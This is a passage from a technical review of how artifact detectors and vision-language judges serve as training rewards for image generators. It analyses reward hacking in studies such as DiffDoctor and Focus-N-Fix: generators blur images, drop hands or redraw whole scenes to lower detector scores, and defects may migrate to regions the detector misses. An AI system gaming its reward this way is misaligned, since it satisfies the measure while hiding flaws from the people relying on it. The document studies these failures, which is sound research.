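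Zhang and colleagues used this second-stage detector as the aid in BoxFlow-GRPO, their method for training generators. The detector flags 44 percent of artifact-free images, so part of any gain in a generator's score could come from fewer false alarms.

### Yes-or-no questions

A vision-language check often asks only whether an image contains an artifact. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SALART-VQA*, tested 20 models on this question in the spring of 2026, using 475 generated images, each with one obvious defect, and 356 real photographs of similar scenes. Sixteen of the models flagged less than half of the defective images, fewer than random guessing would.

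| Model | Defective images flagged | Real photographs left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 100% |
| People | 100% | 99.5% |

People performed almost perfectly here because the researchers had selected images with one prominent, easily described defect. The SDG-30K annotators had to find every defect in an image, including faint ones, which makes agreement much harder.

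Three further multiple-choice questions asked which part of the image was defective, which box contained the defect and which description fitted it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, answered all four questions correctly for only 53 percent of the defective images. It often gave the right verdict but picked the wrong place or description. If a model flags the violinist image because of the bow, which is drawn correctly, a generator trained on the verdict alone could raise its score by redrawing the bow while leaving the fingers fused.

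The benchmark also includes 119 generated images from before the researchers edited a defect into them. The models got the same answer options as for the edited versions, plus "none of these", which was now correct because the images may have had other flaws but not the ones described. Claude Opus 4.6 chose "none of these" on all three follow-up questions for 96 percent of the real photographs, but for less than 1 percent of these generated images. A low false-alarm rate on photographs is therefore weak evidence of a low rate in training, where every image comes from a generator.

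A model that answers "no" when asked whether an image has a defect may still respond to the defect. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, flagged only 21 percent of the defective images but picked the correct description for 52 percent, compared with 20 percent by chance. It had answered "no" for most of the images whose description it picked correctly.

A vision-language check could be more useful as a reward than its yes-or-no answers suggest if the reward is based on the probability of "yes", as in ArtifactReward, the check described earlier. Even if "no" is always the more likely answer, the probability of "yes" may be higher for worse images, and GRPO needs only such differences within a group. However, Zhang, Sun and colleagues scored final answers, so their results don't show how well the probabilities rank images.

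Judges of prompt fidelity have a weakness of their own: the vision-language judges that researchers tested gave inflated scores to manipulated images.

### One model, opposite errors

GPT-5.4 flagged 88 percent of the artifact-free images in SDG-30K but less than 5 percent of the obviously defective images in SalArt-VQA. The two tests set different tasks. The SDG prompt describes the model as an image quality evaluator and instructs it to draw a box around every issue. The listed defects include overly smooth textures and inconsistent shadows, and the severity scale includes barely perceptible flaws. The model can return an empty list, but almost everything else in the prompt encourages it to find something.

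The SalArt-VQA prompt instead encourages "no" answers. It instructs the model to answer "yes" only if there is an obvious abnormality, not just because an image looks generated or slightly imperfect. It also includes a statement that the image may be a real photograph, in which case the answer should be "no". A model that cannot determine whether a scene is real may therefore answer "no" even when it has detected something odd.

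The images also differed. The clean images in SDG-30K came from generators and may contain faint flaws that the annotators let pass, while those in the yes-or-no test were photographs. Neither team tried both prompts on the same model and images, so the effect of the wording alone is unknown. It is probably large, because GPT-5.4 missed nearly all the defects when asked for a yes-or-no answer and reported far too many when asked for a list.

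A detection rate thus applies only to a specific combination of model, question and threshold. If a developer rewrites the question partway through a project, the defects that the aid detects poorly may change too.

### What scaffolding recovers

Burgess, Abdal and colleagues (2026), in *ArtifactLens*, tried to recover missed defects without retraining the vision-language model. Their scaffolding, meaning the extra steps around the unchanged model, works as follows:

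1. The system splits the task into separate questions, such as whether a hand is deformed or a leg is missing.
2. For each question, an object detector finds the relevant people or body parts, and the model receives enlarged crops along with the full image.
3. The prompt includes ten labelled examples that resemble the image, half of them with artifacts.
4. A language model rewrites the instructions several times, and the system keeps the version that works best on labelled images.
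5. If the answer to any question is "yes" for any crop, the system flags the image.

The team tested the system on five collections of images containing people, counting only defects of human anatomy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average F1 rose from 0.560 to 0.817, and GPT-4o's from 0.217 to 0.802. The labelled examples helped most. In a separate comparison on one collection, removing them lowered the average F1 across five models by 0.265, compared with 0.022 for removing the rewriting of instructions.

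These gains are smaller than they look because between 65 and 71 percent of the images in the five collections have an artifact, so flagging every image would give an average F1 of about 0.81. The scaffolding raised Gemini's recall from 44 to 91 percent but lowered its precision from 82 to 76 percent. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that Gemini flagged about 60 percent of clean images with the scaffolding, up from about 20 percent without it.

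Part of the improvement therefore came from flagging more images, whether defective or clean. Flagging extra images at random until the false-alarm rate was the same would have raised recall to only about 73 percent. Actual recall was 18 points higher than that, so the scaffolding also made the model better at telling defective images from clean ones.

Burgess and colleagues also noticed that the threshold mattered. The automatically written instructions tended to be cautious and have the model report an artifact only when it was very confident. The F1 was 0.049 higher when the researchers deliberately generated instructions with many levels of caution.

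The scaffolding helped much less with objects. In a simpler version with only examples and rewritten instructions, Gemini's F1 for misshapen objects went from 0.401 to 0.403, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.230 to 0.364. For animals, Gemini's F1 rose from 0.488 to 0.676, so the method works beyond people, but apparently not for every kind of defect.

Adopting such a system could thus give a developer an aid that catches many more malformed hands but hardly any more malformed chairs. That would raise d_hand / d_chair, and so raise the number of chairs a generator could break per repaired hand and still be rewarded in training. An aid can therefore become more accurate overall and still increase the training pressure to move defects.

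### Where the misses fall

The detector scores for SDG-30K pool all artifacts, with no separate recall by region, object size, or subject versus background. The most direct breakdown is still from Li and colleagues, who measured 85 percent for anatomy and 55 percent for objects. That breakdown is by type of defect, so it doesn't show whether a malformed chair is easier to detect in the foreground than in a corner.

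SalArt-VQA also reports results by type of defect, which differ between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all four questions correctly for 64 percent of implausible details, such as impossible reflections or garbled text, but for only 42 percent of cases where a single part was warped or smeared. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on implausible details, at 10 percent, than on warped or smeared parts, at 20 percent. A developer would therefore have to test each aid separately to find which types of defect it handles poorly. Combining models would help only up to a point, because for 148 of the 475 defective images, none of the 20 models answered all four questions correctly.

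Small size probably makes defects harder to find. Burgess and colleagues asked ten people to look for malformed hands in 600 images. Even by majority vote, they found only 62 percent of the images originally labeled defective. They disagreed most when the affected area was small, blurred, dark or partly hidden, or when the scene contained many hands.

Enlarging parts of the image seems to help models too. On one of the five collections, splitting the task into separate questions with crops raised the average F1 across five models from 0.305 to 0.424, without examples or rewritten instructions. But the researchers introduced the crops and the separate questions at the same time, so the effect of enlargement alone is unclear. This version of the system also cropped only regions matching the search terms "face", "hand" and "human", so it never enlarged objects such as a chair or a distant window.

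Background defects can also be missing from the training data. *See and Fix the Flaws* describes how to make training images by adding artificial defects to real photographs. Its instructions select parts with clear boundaries, such as hands and wheels, and exclude leaves, hair and members of a crowd as outermost parts to alter. A detector trained on these images would get few examples of malformed foliage or crowds, although it might still generalize to them.

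In SDG-30K, the annotators boxed background defects, but those defects get lower importance scores by design. Gemini 3 Pro scored each box from 1 to 100 on how easily a viewer would notice the defect, how much it changes the meaning, how large it is and where it is. A defect on the main subject scores higher for location than one in the background.

These scores act as the weights w_i in the penalty formula. Suppose a malformed hand has an importance of 80 and a malformed background chair 20. With the detection rates from Li and colleagues, training would favour a trade if it broke fewer than

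(0.85 × 80) / (0.55 × 20) ≈ 6.2

chairs for each hand it repaired. If viewers also consider the hand four times as serious, any trade that breaks more than four chairs per hand does more harm than good. Training would still favour it up to 6.2. If viewers consider the hand only twice as serious, the harmful range starts at two chairs.

The lower scores for background defects are reasonable if viewers mind those defects less. To check the scores, Zhang and colleagues had two people rate 500 boxes, and 97 percent of their ratings were within one level of Gemini's on the five-level severity scale. But the raters used the same rubric as Gemini, so the check doesn't show whether ordinary viewers would discount background defects as much.

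By contrast, heatmap models seem to mark faces and hands too often. Liang and colleagues noticed that their annotators marked these parts more often than necessary, partly because people naturally look there. They gave the annotators frequent feedback to correct this and considered the remaining problem minor. ImageDoctor was trained on the same annotations, and Zhang and colleagues show examples in which its heatmap marks correct faces and hands. They don't report how often this happens.

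Researchers could use SDG-30K to test directly for spatial patterns, since every human-drawn box has a size and a position. They would also need to know how many of those boxes the second group of people found. If that group found few of the background defects, low detector recall there would partly reflect disagreement about what counts as a defect. If the group found most of them and the detector did not, the detector would have a real weakness in the background.

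## Training by gradient through an artifact detector

DiffDoctor (Wang et al., ICCV 2025) trains a generator directly against an artifact heatmap. Wang and colleagues describe it as the first method, to their knowledge, to tune a diffusion model with feedback on individual pixels. Training against a detector that raised many false alarms made the images blurry, but with a better detector, people noticed fewer artifacts.

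### Building the detector

The detector's training data began with about 25,000 images with marked defects, taken from RichHF-18K and a similar collection, PAL4VST. A detector trained only on these images marked almost every face and limb, correct or not. The existing test images also contained few correct hands, so earlier tests had not exposed the problem.

Wang and colleagues corrected it in three stages. They first added real photographs, which they treated as free of artifacts and so did not have to label.

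The second stage added images from recent generators, which draw more hands correctly. A vision-language model sorted images into categories, and the researchers looked for those where the detector's confidence was abnormally high or low. A language model then wrote new prompts for those categories, and the recent generators produced the images. People labelled 2,000 of the hardest cases.

In the third stage, the detector labelled the remaining images itself, which brought the total to over a million. Generators usually draw large faces well and small ones badly, so the detector could have learned to treat every small face as defective. To prevent this, the program took images in which the detector had found nothing suspicious, shrank them, and padded them back to their original size. This gave the detector many examples of small, correct faces. But any defect the detector had missed in these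 images also shrank and went back into training as a clean example.

The team measured the results on 771 generated and real images. For each pixel, p is the labelled value and q is the detector's confidence. The average of p · log(p/q) over all pixels measures misses. A defective pixel with p = 1 adds about 0.7 to the sum if q = 0.5, but about 4.6 if q = 0.01. The same average with 1 − p and 1 − q in place of p and q measures false alarms. The table gives both averages multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

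| Training data | Misses | False alarms | False alarms on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier collections only | 1.059 | 7.044 | 6.082 |
| Plus real photographs | 1.111 | 4.803 | 1.558 |
| Plus hand-labelled hard cases | 0.981 | 2.983 | 0.458 |
| Plus machine-labelled images | 1.004 | 2.231 | 0.371 |

The false-alarm measure fell by 68 percent and the miss measure by only 5 percent. Machine labelling made misses slightly worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may have added so many clean regions that the detector became less likely to flag defects. The extra data therefore mostly taught the detector not to flag correct hands. Migration depends on which defects the detector still misses, and the averages do not break those down by region.

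In an outside test, Burgess and colleagues ran the finished detector on their five collections of images with people, using its recommended threshold. It flagged only 42.5 percent of the images with anatomical defects, with a precision of 78.3 percent. Given how common artifacts are in those collections, it must also have flagged roughly a quarter of the clean images. They think the detector responds mainly to missing or extra body parts and less to deformed ones. That would be surprising, since the DiffDoctor definition of an artifact lists distorted hands and faces first, but the labelling may have differed from it in practice.

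### The pixel loss

During training, the detector stays fixed and only the generator changes. Each round works as follows:

1. The generator turns random noise into an image for one of 3,000 training prompts, most of them about people, animals or written words.
2. The detector produces a heatmap C of the image.
3. A mask M selects the pixels whose confidence is above a threshold of 0.1.
4. The program averages the confidence over the N selected pixels.
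5. It works backward from this average through the detector and the image decoder into the generator, and adjusts the weights to lower it.

The loss in step 4 is

L_pixel = (1/N) · Σ M · C

In one FLUX.1 set-up, the backward pass covered only the last of five denoising steps. Training updated a small set of added weights (LoRA layers) and left the original weights frozen.

Suppose the detector marks the violinist's fused fingers with a confidence of 0.9 over 9,000 pixels and the bent chair leg with 0.2 over 1,000 pixels. The loss is (8,100 + 200) / 10,000 = 0.83, and the chair leg contributes about 2 percent of it. A defect's weight in the loss grows with its area, so a small malformed face in the background counts for little, however unpleasant a viewer finds it.

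If the confidence over the chair leg were 0.09, the mask would exclude it. The leg could then change only as a side effect of changes to the hand, or because the detector's output for the hand also depends on the surroundings.

Wang and colleagues also compared using all pixels with using only the single most suspicious pixel in each image. The all-pixel version improved faster and more steadily, though both ended at similar confidence levels after about ten epochs. (An epoch is one pass through the training prompts.)

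### When the detector flags correct hands

The run that failed used a detector that, like the version trained only on the earlier collections, flagged most faces and limbs. Training sharply lowered the detector's confidence, which was the objective, but the images became blurry. Their average score from ImageReward, a preference reward not used in the training, fell from 1.179 to about −0.9.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the false alarms were to blame. The penalty formula, which so far has ignored false alarms, shows why they could be. Let p be the share of hands that are malformed, d the probability that the detector flags a malformed hand and f the probability that it flags a correct one. The share of hands it flags is

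p · d + (1 − p) · f

so repairing a hand lowers the expected number of flags by only d − f. In the violinist example, 60 of 100 hands are malformed. If d is 0.95 and f is 0.90, the detector flags 93 hands, and repairing all 60 would lower that to just 90. Blurring every hand until the detector no longer recognizes it could lower the number to nearly zero. With a better detector, say d = 0.85 and f = 0.10, the same repairs would cut the flags from 55 to 10.

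Of the five possible outcomes, this was replacement by a global change. The whole image lost the detail that would make a hand correct or malformed, so the malformed hands neither moved to the background nor stayed in place unnoticed.

Blur evaded the detector surprisingly well, given that RichHF-18K's annotation rules count excessive blur as a defect. A detector trained on these labels can evidently fail to learn that rule. If nearly every hand in the training data is marked as an artifact, the detector can predict the label just by recognizing a hand, and a blurred hand is harder to recognize.

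A related experiment also suggests that results depend on the detector's quality. In *DIAMOND* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2026), the generator's weights stay fixed. At each denoising step, the program estimates the finished image, runs an artifact detector on it, and shifts the unfinished image in the direction that lowers the detector's confidence. With the DiffDoctor detector, ImageReward was 0.968, about the same as the base model's 0.961. With a detector based on RichHF-18K, it fell to 0.922, and the researchers saw excessive new artifacts and large changes to the image.

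### Results with the better detector

Wang and colleagues then trained the generators FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and Kolors with the improved detector. They stopped training before the images deteriorated and used the same detector to count the images with artifacts.

| Generator | Flagged before training | Flagged after training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 82.66% | 22.00% | 73% |
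| SDXL | 55.33% | 27.50% | 50% |
| Kolors | 65.31% | 29.33% | 55% |

The generators improved on test prompts that were not used in training. But the detector used to measure this improvement had also supplied the training reward. These percentages would fall just as much if the generators hid malformed hands as if they fixed them.

The miss rate that Burgess and colleagues found can't be used to correct these percentages. A detector that flags 42.5 percent of defective images and a quarter of clean ones can flag at most 42.5 percent of any set, but here the detector flagged 82.66 percent. The difference probably comes from the threshold, the difficult prompts, or both.

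Human judgements provide a check that doesn't depend on the detector. Wang and colleagues showed 24 people pairs of images from the same generator, one made before training and one after. The participants chose which image had fewer artifacts and which had better overall quality. For the three generators, they chose the trained version as having fewer artifacts in 63.64, 68.18 and 60.98 percent of comparisons. The two versions were rated about even on quality.

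### Comparing the human and detector results

The share of FLUX.1 images that the detector flagged fell by about 61 percentage points, while the trained generators' win rate in pairwise comparisons on artifacts was at most 18 points above an even split. Subtracting one figure from the other does not give the share of defects that training concealed, because the first is a share of images and the second is a share of choices between pairs.

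One way to put them on the same scale is to assume that people notice every artifact, always prefer an image without one, and choose at random when both images or neither have one. If p₀ is the share of images with artifacts before training and p₁ the share afterward, the trained generator's expected win rate is

W = 1/2 + (p₀ − p₁) / 2

If the detector's counts were right, the trained generator would win 80 percent of comparisons for FLUX.1, 64 percent for SDXL and 68 percent for Kolors. The highest win rate people gave any of the three was 68 percent, so at least for FLUX.1 they saw a smaller improvement than the counts imply.

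Concealment would explain this, but so would several harmless causes. People overlook artifacts, which makes more of their choices random and pulls the win rate toward 50 percent. Some of the flags that disappeared may have been false alarms on correct hands. People may also have counted faults the detector wasn't designed to find, such as floating objects. When both images have artifacts, people probably compare how bad they are, which could move the result in either direction. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to have people label artifacts in the trained generator's images, then compare those labels with the heatmaps.

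The study gives fairly good evidence against full migration. If every repaired hand had led to an equally visible defect elsewhere, the two versions would have looked equally flawed and each would have won about half the comparisons. Pure concealment would also have produced an even split, because it would leave the visible defects unchanged. The trained version won clearly more than half for all three generators, so training probably removed some defects that people could see.

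Partial migration would still fit these results. In the first section's invented example of migration, the chairs get worse but total defects fall, so a careful viewer would still prefer the trained generator. A less careful viewer might look only at the hands, since people tend to look at hands and faces, and would prefer it even more strongly.

Nobody recorded where the remaining defects were, either by asking the study's participants or in a separate count. A participant's vote doesn't show whether the losing image had a bad hand or a bad window frame. The even result on quality doesn't help much either, because better hands could easily offset a few extra background defects, or participants could easily miss those defects.

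### An outside replication

Polowczyk and colleagues retrained two versions of FLUX.1 with the DiffDoctor method. They tested the retrained models only on pairs of prompt and starting noise for which the detector had flagged the original generator's image, so the starting rate of flagged images was 100 percent by design.

This selection exaggerates any improvement. An image may have been flagged partly because of unlucky starting noise, in which case almost any change to the generator will produce a different and often better image. The team also trained the same generators on HPSv2, a preference reward that scores the whole image, which gives a rough estimate of how many flags disappear without training on artifact heatmaps.

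| Generator and prompts | Still flagged after DiffDoctor training | Still flagged after HPSv2 training |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev], people | 44.0% | 76.0% |
| FLUX.1 [dev], words | 47.0% | 56.8% |
| FLUX.1 [dev], animals | 58.7% | 76.0% |
| FLUX.1 [schnell], people | 65.3% | 91.8% |

DiffDoctor training did better than HPSv2 training in every row, so the heatmap had an effect of its own. For words, though, most of the apparent improvement also appeared with HPSv2. The comparison isn't exact, because HPSv2 training changed the word images about twice as much, and a larger change makes an image that was flagged by chance more likely to pass the next time. The test also counted artifacts with the DiffDoctor detector, so it can't show whether training removed them or hid them from the detector.

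### Changes in low-confidence areas

Wang and colleagues compared images that FLUX.1 made from the same prompt and noise before and after training. The layout stayed almost the same, and they say that areas with low artifact confidence "are not greatly modified". This would count against artifacts moving to unflagged regions, since a region that doesn't change can't gain new ones.

In the replication, pixels in pictures of people from FLUX.1 [dev] changed about twice as much inside the areas flagged in the original image as outside them. The average changes were 26.0 and 12.4, apparently on the usual colour scale from 0 to 255. But the flagged areas covered only 0.525 percent of the image, so about 99 percent of the total change took place outside them.

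This doesn't necessarily contradict the remark. If a brick wall shifts by two pixels, many colour values change a lot although a viewer sees the same wall, while a chair leg that bends into the floor may change few pixels. The measurement shows that the unflagged regions changed, but not whether they got better or worse. Wang and colleagues based their remark on looking at the images, which is a better way to judge appearance but could miss a modest rise in rare defects.

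### A generator with less room to improve

Wang and colleagues also tried the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older and weaker generator. The detector's average confidence over the whole image fell only from 6.51 to 5.96 percent, compared with a fall from 1.56 to 0.47 percent for FLUX.1.

In one example, Stable Diffusion 1.5 reduced the penalty by leaving out a man's right hand. The researchers attribute this to punishing bad images without showing the generator good ones. FLUX.1 draws good hands often enough for training to make them more common, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 rarely does, so its least penalized images tend to have fewer hands.

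The capacity argument from the theory section suggests that migration would be easiest to find in a generator with little spare capacity, because only then do repairs start to reduce quality elsewhere. FLUX.1 apparently had plenty of spare capacity, at least early in training, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 probably had much less. The better results for FLUX.1 are therefore weak evidence about whether a weaker generator, or FLUX.1 after much longer training, would improve hands while making backgrounds worse.

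### Training for too long

Even with the better detector, longer training eventually damaged the images. By the tenth epoch, FLUX.1 was producing overly smooth patterns, and its ImageReward score had fallen to 0.904. The detector's confidence had almost levelled off by then, but further training still lowered it while the images got worse. The damage again affected the whole image, though it was much milder than the blur in the failed run.

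To slow the damage, Wang and colleagues added a second loss, L_real, which repeats the generator's original flow-matching training on real images. The total loss is

L = L_pixel + 0.25 · L_real

With this extra loss, the ImageReward score at epoch 10 was 1.180, almost the same as the base model's 1.179. The extra loss pulls the generator toward real images, whereas the usual KL penalty pulls it toward the base model. This may be why the layouts shifted more with the extra loss than without it. These shifts make it harder to test whether artifacts migrate, because more of the scene changes for reasons unrelated to the detector.

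The extra loss only delayed the damage, and by epoch 30 the images had deteriorated. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found something similar with a KL penalty and different rewards. The penalty slowed training, but runs with and without it showed the same kinds of reward hacking once they had reached about the same reward. Both groups of researchers still recommend stopping early.

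ImageReward is not a reliable signal for when to stop training. In the runs with real images, its score rose abnormally while the images were collapsing. Wang and colleagues suspect that their method had "hacked" this score too, although ImageReward was not used in training. A held-out model can evidently share a weakness with the detector, or give high scores to the smooth images that over-training produces, so people would have to look at the images to be sure.

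Polowczyk and colleagues produced a clearer case of defects that escape the DiffDoctor detector. Their method normally applies a strong correction in the first denoising steps and a weak one in the last. When they kept the correction strong throughout, the share of images the detector flagged fell from 15.5 to 3.5 percent. However, ImageReward also fell, from 0.968 to 0.668, and the images had visible glitches and noise that the detector did not reliably detect.

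This result shows that following this detector's gradient too far can create new visible defects that the detector misses. It does not show migration, meaning a shift in defect rates caused by training, because the generator's weights did not change. A generator trained with the same gradient might also learn to produce these defects, though probably less easily than a method that corrects each image separately.

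### Defects outside the definition

DiffDoctor's detector also misses some flaws by design, such as floating objects, which its definition of an artifact excludes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a vision-language model capable of complex reasoning could eventually replace the detector. They also note that the method can correct only the kinds of artifacts that appear during training, and the training prompts were mostly about people, animals and words.

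The expected result for floating objects is neglect, meaning that about as many appear after training as before. Their number would rise only if a change that repaired hands or lettering also disturbed how the generator places objects. A large rise seems unlikely in the early-stopped runs, where FLUX.1 kept its layouts almost unchanged. It is more plausible with the real-image loss, which shifted the layouts, but the detector would miss it in either case.

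## Experiments that measured change outside flagged regions

The DiffDoctor study did not check the unflagged regions for new defects. *Focus-N-Fix* (Xing, Saha and colleagues, 2025) penalizes the generator during training for changing anything outside the flagged regions. People saw worse artifacts than before in 7 of 100 images after this training, compared with 23 of 100 after the same kind of training without the penalty.

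### The regional constraint

The baseline was DRaFT, the direct reward fine-tuning method of Clark and colleagues, which simply maximizes the reward. Focus-N-Fix maximizes

reward(I) − β · ‖(1 − M) ⊙ (I₀ − I)‖

Here I₀ is the base model's image, and I is the image that the generator in training makes from the same prompt and noise. The mask M is 1 in flagged regions and 0 elsewhere, so multiplying by 1 − M removes the flagged pixels from the comparison. The double bars mean squaring the remaining differences, adding them up and taking the square root. A larger weight β penalizes changes outside the flagged regions more strongly, and β = 0 gives plain DRaFT.

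In the artifact experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4, each training step works as follows:

1. The program draws a prompt and some starting noise.
2. The frozen base model turns them into a reference image.
3. The heatmap model of Liang and colleagues marks the defects in the reference image. The program applies a threshold, keeps the main connected areas and enlarges them slightly to form the mask.
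4. The generator in training makes its own image from the same prompt and noise.
5. The model of Liang and colleagues gives this new image a single plausibility score, which serves as the reward.
6. The program subtracts the penalty, works backward through the last two of the 50 denoising steps, and adjusts a small set of added weights.

The mask always comes from the base model's image. If the base model drew a straight chair leg and the trained generator bends it, the changed pixels raise the penalty even if the aid can't recognize a bent leg. The constraint therefore discourages artifacts from moving to unflagged regions.

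### What people saw

For the artifact test, Xing and colleagues chose 100 prompts for which the base model had produced obvious artifacts. Eleven people compared each new image with the base model's. They gave +1 if they preferred the new image, 0 if the two were comparable and −1 if they preferred the old one. An average score of 0.2 means votes for the new images exceeded votes for the old by 20 percentage points. The supplement to *Focus-N-Fix* also reports how many images improved or got worse by a margin of three votes.

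| Method | Artifact score | Images improved | Images made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward guidance | 0.017 | 28 | 21 |
| Reward guidance in flagged regions only | 0.019 | 24 | 21 |
| DRaFT | 0.207 | 54 | 23 |
| DRaFT with the regional constraint | 0.294 | 56 | 7 |

DRaFT repaired almost as many images as the constrained method, but it damaged three times as many. The votes don't show where the damage was. An image could get worse because a defect appeared in a previously clean region, because the original defect grew, or because the generator drew a different scene with new defects.

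Reward guidance, like DIAMOND, adjusts each denoising step without changing the generator's weights. Limiting the adjustments to flagged regions left the number of worsened images at 21, so at least for this method, the restriction did not prevent damage. Some of the damage may also have been inside the flagged regions.

As in the DiffDoctor replication, the test used only scenes that the base model had drawn badly, which inflates the number of improved images. DRaFT probably benefited more from this because it changes images more, so the constraint's real advantage may be larger than the table shows.

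A second experiment avoids most of that problem. Xing and colleagues trained the generator using a classifier of sexually explicit content as the reward, then tested it on 100 prompts for which the base model had produced overly sexual images. The reward did not measure artifacts, and the base images were not selected for having them. After DRaFT training, the artifact score was −0.097, so people preferred the base model's images on artifacts slightly more often. With the constraint, the score was 0.042.

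This supports one of the theory section's two conditions for migration, that improving what a reward measures can increase defects it does not measure. But the effect was small, and large changes to an image don't always cause it. Safe Latent Diffusion, an existing method that steers generation away from unsafe content, also changed the images a lot but had the best artifact score, 0.092.

The weight changes from DRaFT training on the safety reward evidently also affected abilities unrelated to sexual content. On 1,632 general prompts, many of them unrelated to sexual content, a measure of how well images match their prompts fell by an average of 0.0256 for the generator SDXL, compared with 0.002 under the constraint. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the difference was clearest for simple prompts, unusual perspectives, and the properties and positions of objects.

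### Redrawn scenes

The examples suggest that one way DRaFT made images worse was by replacing the whole picture. For the prompt "A stop sign out in the middle of nowhere", the base model distorted the lettering and scored 0.66. DRaFT produced an entirely different picture, which scored 0.84. The constrained generator kept the original scene and scored 0.92.

For "A power drill", the base model had merged the drill with another object. DRaFT changed the drill's shape and added hands. Xing and colleagues describe this as reward hacking because the generator altered the structure of the image to avoid artifacts instead of correcting the defective region. In a third example, DRaFT removed the distorted writing on a coffee mug instead of fixing it.

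Of these examples, the added hands come closest to a new problem in another part of the image. Generators often draw hands badly, so adding them could introduce defects. But a single image can't show that artifacts migrate, and Xing and colleagues mention the hands as an unwanted change without saying whether they were malformed or outside the mask.

Researchers disagree about whether a better aid would stop such redrawing. Clark and colleagues attribute reward hacking to flaws in the rewards. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that it results from maximizing the expected reward, even if the reward has no flaws. Without other restrictions, a generator achieves the highest average reward by making only the highest-scoring images.

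In that argument, reward hacking means a loss of variety, which is narrower than its meaning for artifacts, but the argument also applies to the violinist. Training with even a perfect artifact detector would favour whichever composition is easiest to draw cleanly, perhaps one with the hands behind the chair. The regional constraint penalises this switch because it compares each new image with the base model's image from the same noise.

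### How much of the image changed

The supplement measured how far the trained generators' images differed from the base model's on the 100 artifact prompts.

| Similarity to the base model's image | DRaFT | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR, from pixel differences (higher is closer) | 15.04 | 21.04 |
| SSIM, from local structure (1 is identical) | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| LPIPS, from features in a neural network (0 is identical) | 0.45 | 0.19 |

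The PSNR figures correspond to a typical change of about 45 per colour value for DRaFT and 23 for the constrained method, on a scale from 0 to 255, so the constraint kept the pictures closer to the originals.

However, these figures cover the whole image, including the flagged regions. If the mask covered 5 percent of the image, a typical change of about 101 inside it and none outside would give the same PSNR as a change of 23 everywhere. Xing and colleagues describe the changes elsewhere as typically imperceptible, but these figures aren't enough to confirm that.

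They also varied the constraint strength β, starting from 0. For the safety reward, they looked for a value that improved the score while keeping PSNR above 20, SSIM above 0.75 and LPIPS below 0.2, and chose 0.0005 after inspecting many images. The same procedure gave 0.001 for the artifact reward. People rated only plain DRaFT and the chosen setting, so there is no curve showing how visible defects change with β. Choosing β by similarity also favours keeping the base model's defects as much as its correct regions.

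At these settings, the penalty discourages new defects but doesn't rule them out. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1 and the 786,432 values in a 512 by 512 image have already changed by a typical 0.09, about the level in the artifact test. If nearly all of them lie outside the mask, the penalty is

0.001 × √786,432 × 0.09 ≈ 0.080

If the generator now also bends a chair leg, changing 12,000 colour values by a further 0.2, the penalty rises to about 0.083. The same bend in an otherwise unchanged image would produce a penalty of 0.022. Because of the square root, a new local defect adds less to the penalty once the rest of the image has drifted. The constrained generator's score in the stop-sign example rose by 0.26, so repairing the flagged hands while bending an unflagged chair leg could still produce a net gain.

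### Defects that the constraint leaves alone

The mask also determines which defects the generator can repair without penalty. Suppose the heatmap gives the violinist's fused fingers 0.9 and the bent chair leg 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. The chair leg then falls outside the mask, so straightening it would incur a penalty, though the plausibility score might rise enough to outweigh it. The constraint makes artifacts less likely to migrate to unflagged regions, but it also makes missed defects more likely to stay.

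The constraint does not penalize the generator for changing pixels inside the mask, so it does not prevent concealment. Human raters saw fewer artifacts than before, which rules out pure concealment, but their ratings don't show how much of the rise in the score came from visible repairs.

False alarms also weaken the protection. If the aid flags a correct hand, the mask allows the hand to change, and training could damage it without a penalty. Heatmap models trained on these annotations do sometimes mark correct faces and hands.

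The mask is used only during training. When the finished generator receives a new prompt, only what it learned from the training images can keep it from changing unflagged regions. The rated images came from evaluation prompts, so the 7 that worsened already include any that did so because the training failed to generalize.

In their conference slides, Xing and colleagues say that preserving most of the image can mitigate most of the reward hacking they observed. The ratings support this for redrawn scenes and other visible damage. Concealment inside the mask would be harder to notice, and the study did not test for it separately.

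### Protecting regions or limiting change

The constrained generator's images changed less overall, and the penalty directed the change toward flagged regions. Either could explain why fewer images got worse. To tell them apart, researchers would need to apply the same penalty to the whole image or weaken DRaFT until its images changed equally little. Xing and colleagues' comparison includes neither control. Clark and colleagues had already found a simple way to weaken DRaFT by multiplying the added weights by a number below 1, which moves the generator partway back to the base model. This limited overfitting to the reward better than a KL penalty or early stopping.

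In *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) separated a similar pair of factors. They made more than 10,000 pairs of images, each with an anatomically plausible picture of a person and a version that was nearly identical except for a deliberately malformed body part. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a generator to fit the preferred image better and the other worse, relative to the base model.

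Plain DPO keeps rewarding a wider gap between the preferred and rejected images. The team gave pixels in the altered area 11 times the normal weight in one experiment and aimed for a fixed, modest gap in another. Gemini 3 Pro counted the images with anatomical errors, and the preference model HPSv3 scored overall quality.

| Version of FLUX.1-dev | Images with anatomical errors | HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|
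| Base model | 41.7% | 10.307 |
| Plain DPO | 29.3% | 9.680 |
| Extra weight on the altered area | 28.3% | 9.717 |
| Fixed gap | 33.7% | 10.355 |
| Both | 28.9% | 10.360 |

Plain DPO reduced anatomical errors but also lowered the overall score. Focusing on the altered area barely raised the score, while limiting the gap restored it. Limiting the gap can thus protect the rest of an image without information about where the defects are.

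The result may not apply to Focus-N-Fix, whose mask penalizes changes outside the defective area instead of adding weight inside it. The loss of quality also did not appear in every generator. SDXL's HPSv3 score rose from 6.371 to 6.526 under plain DPO and to 7.450 under the team's full method.

### Regions without useful feedback

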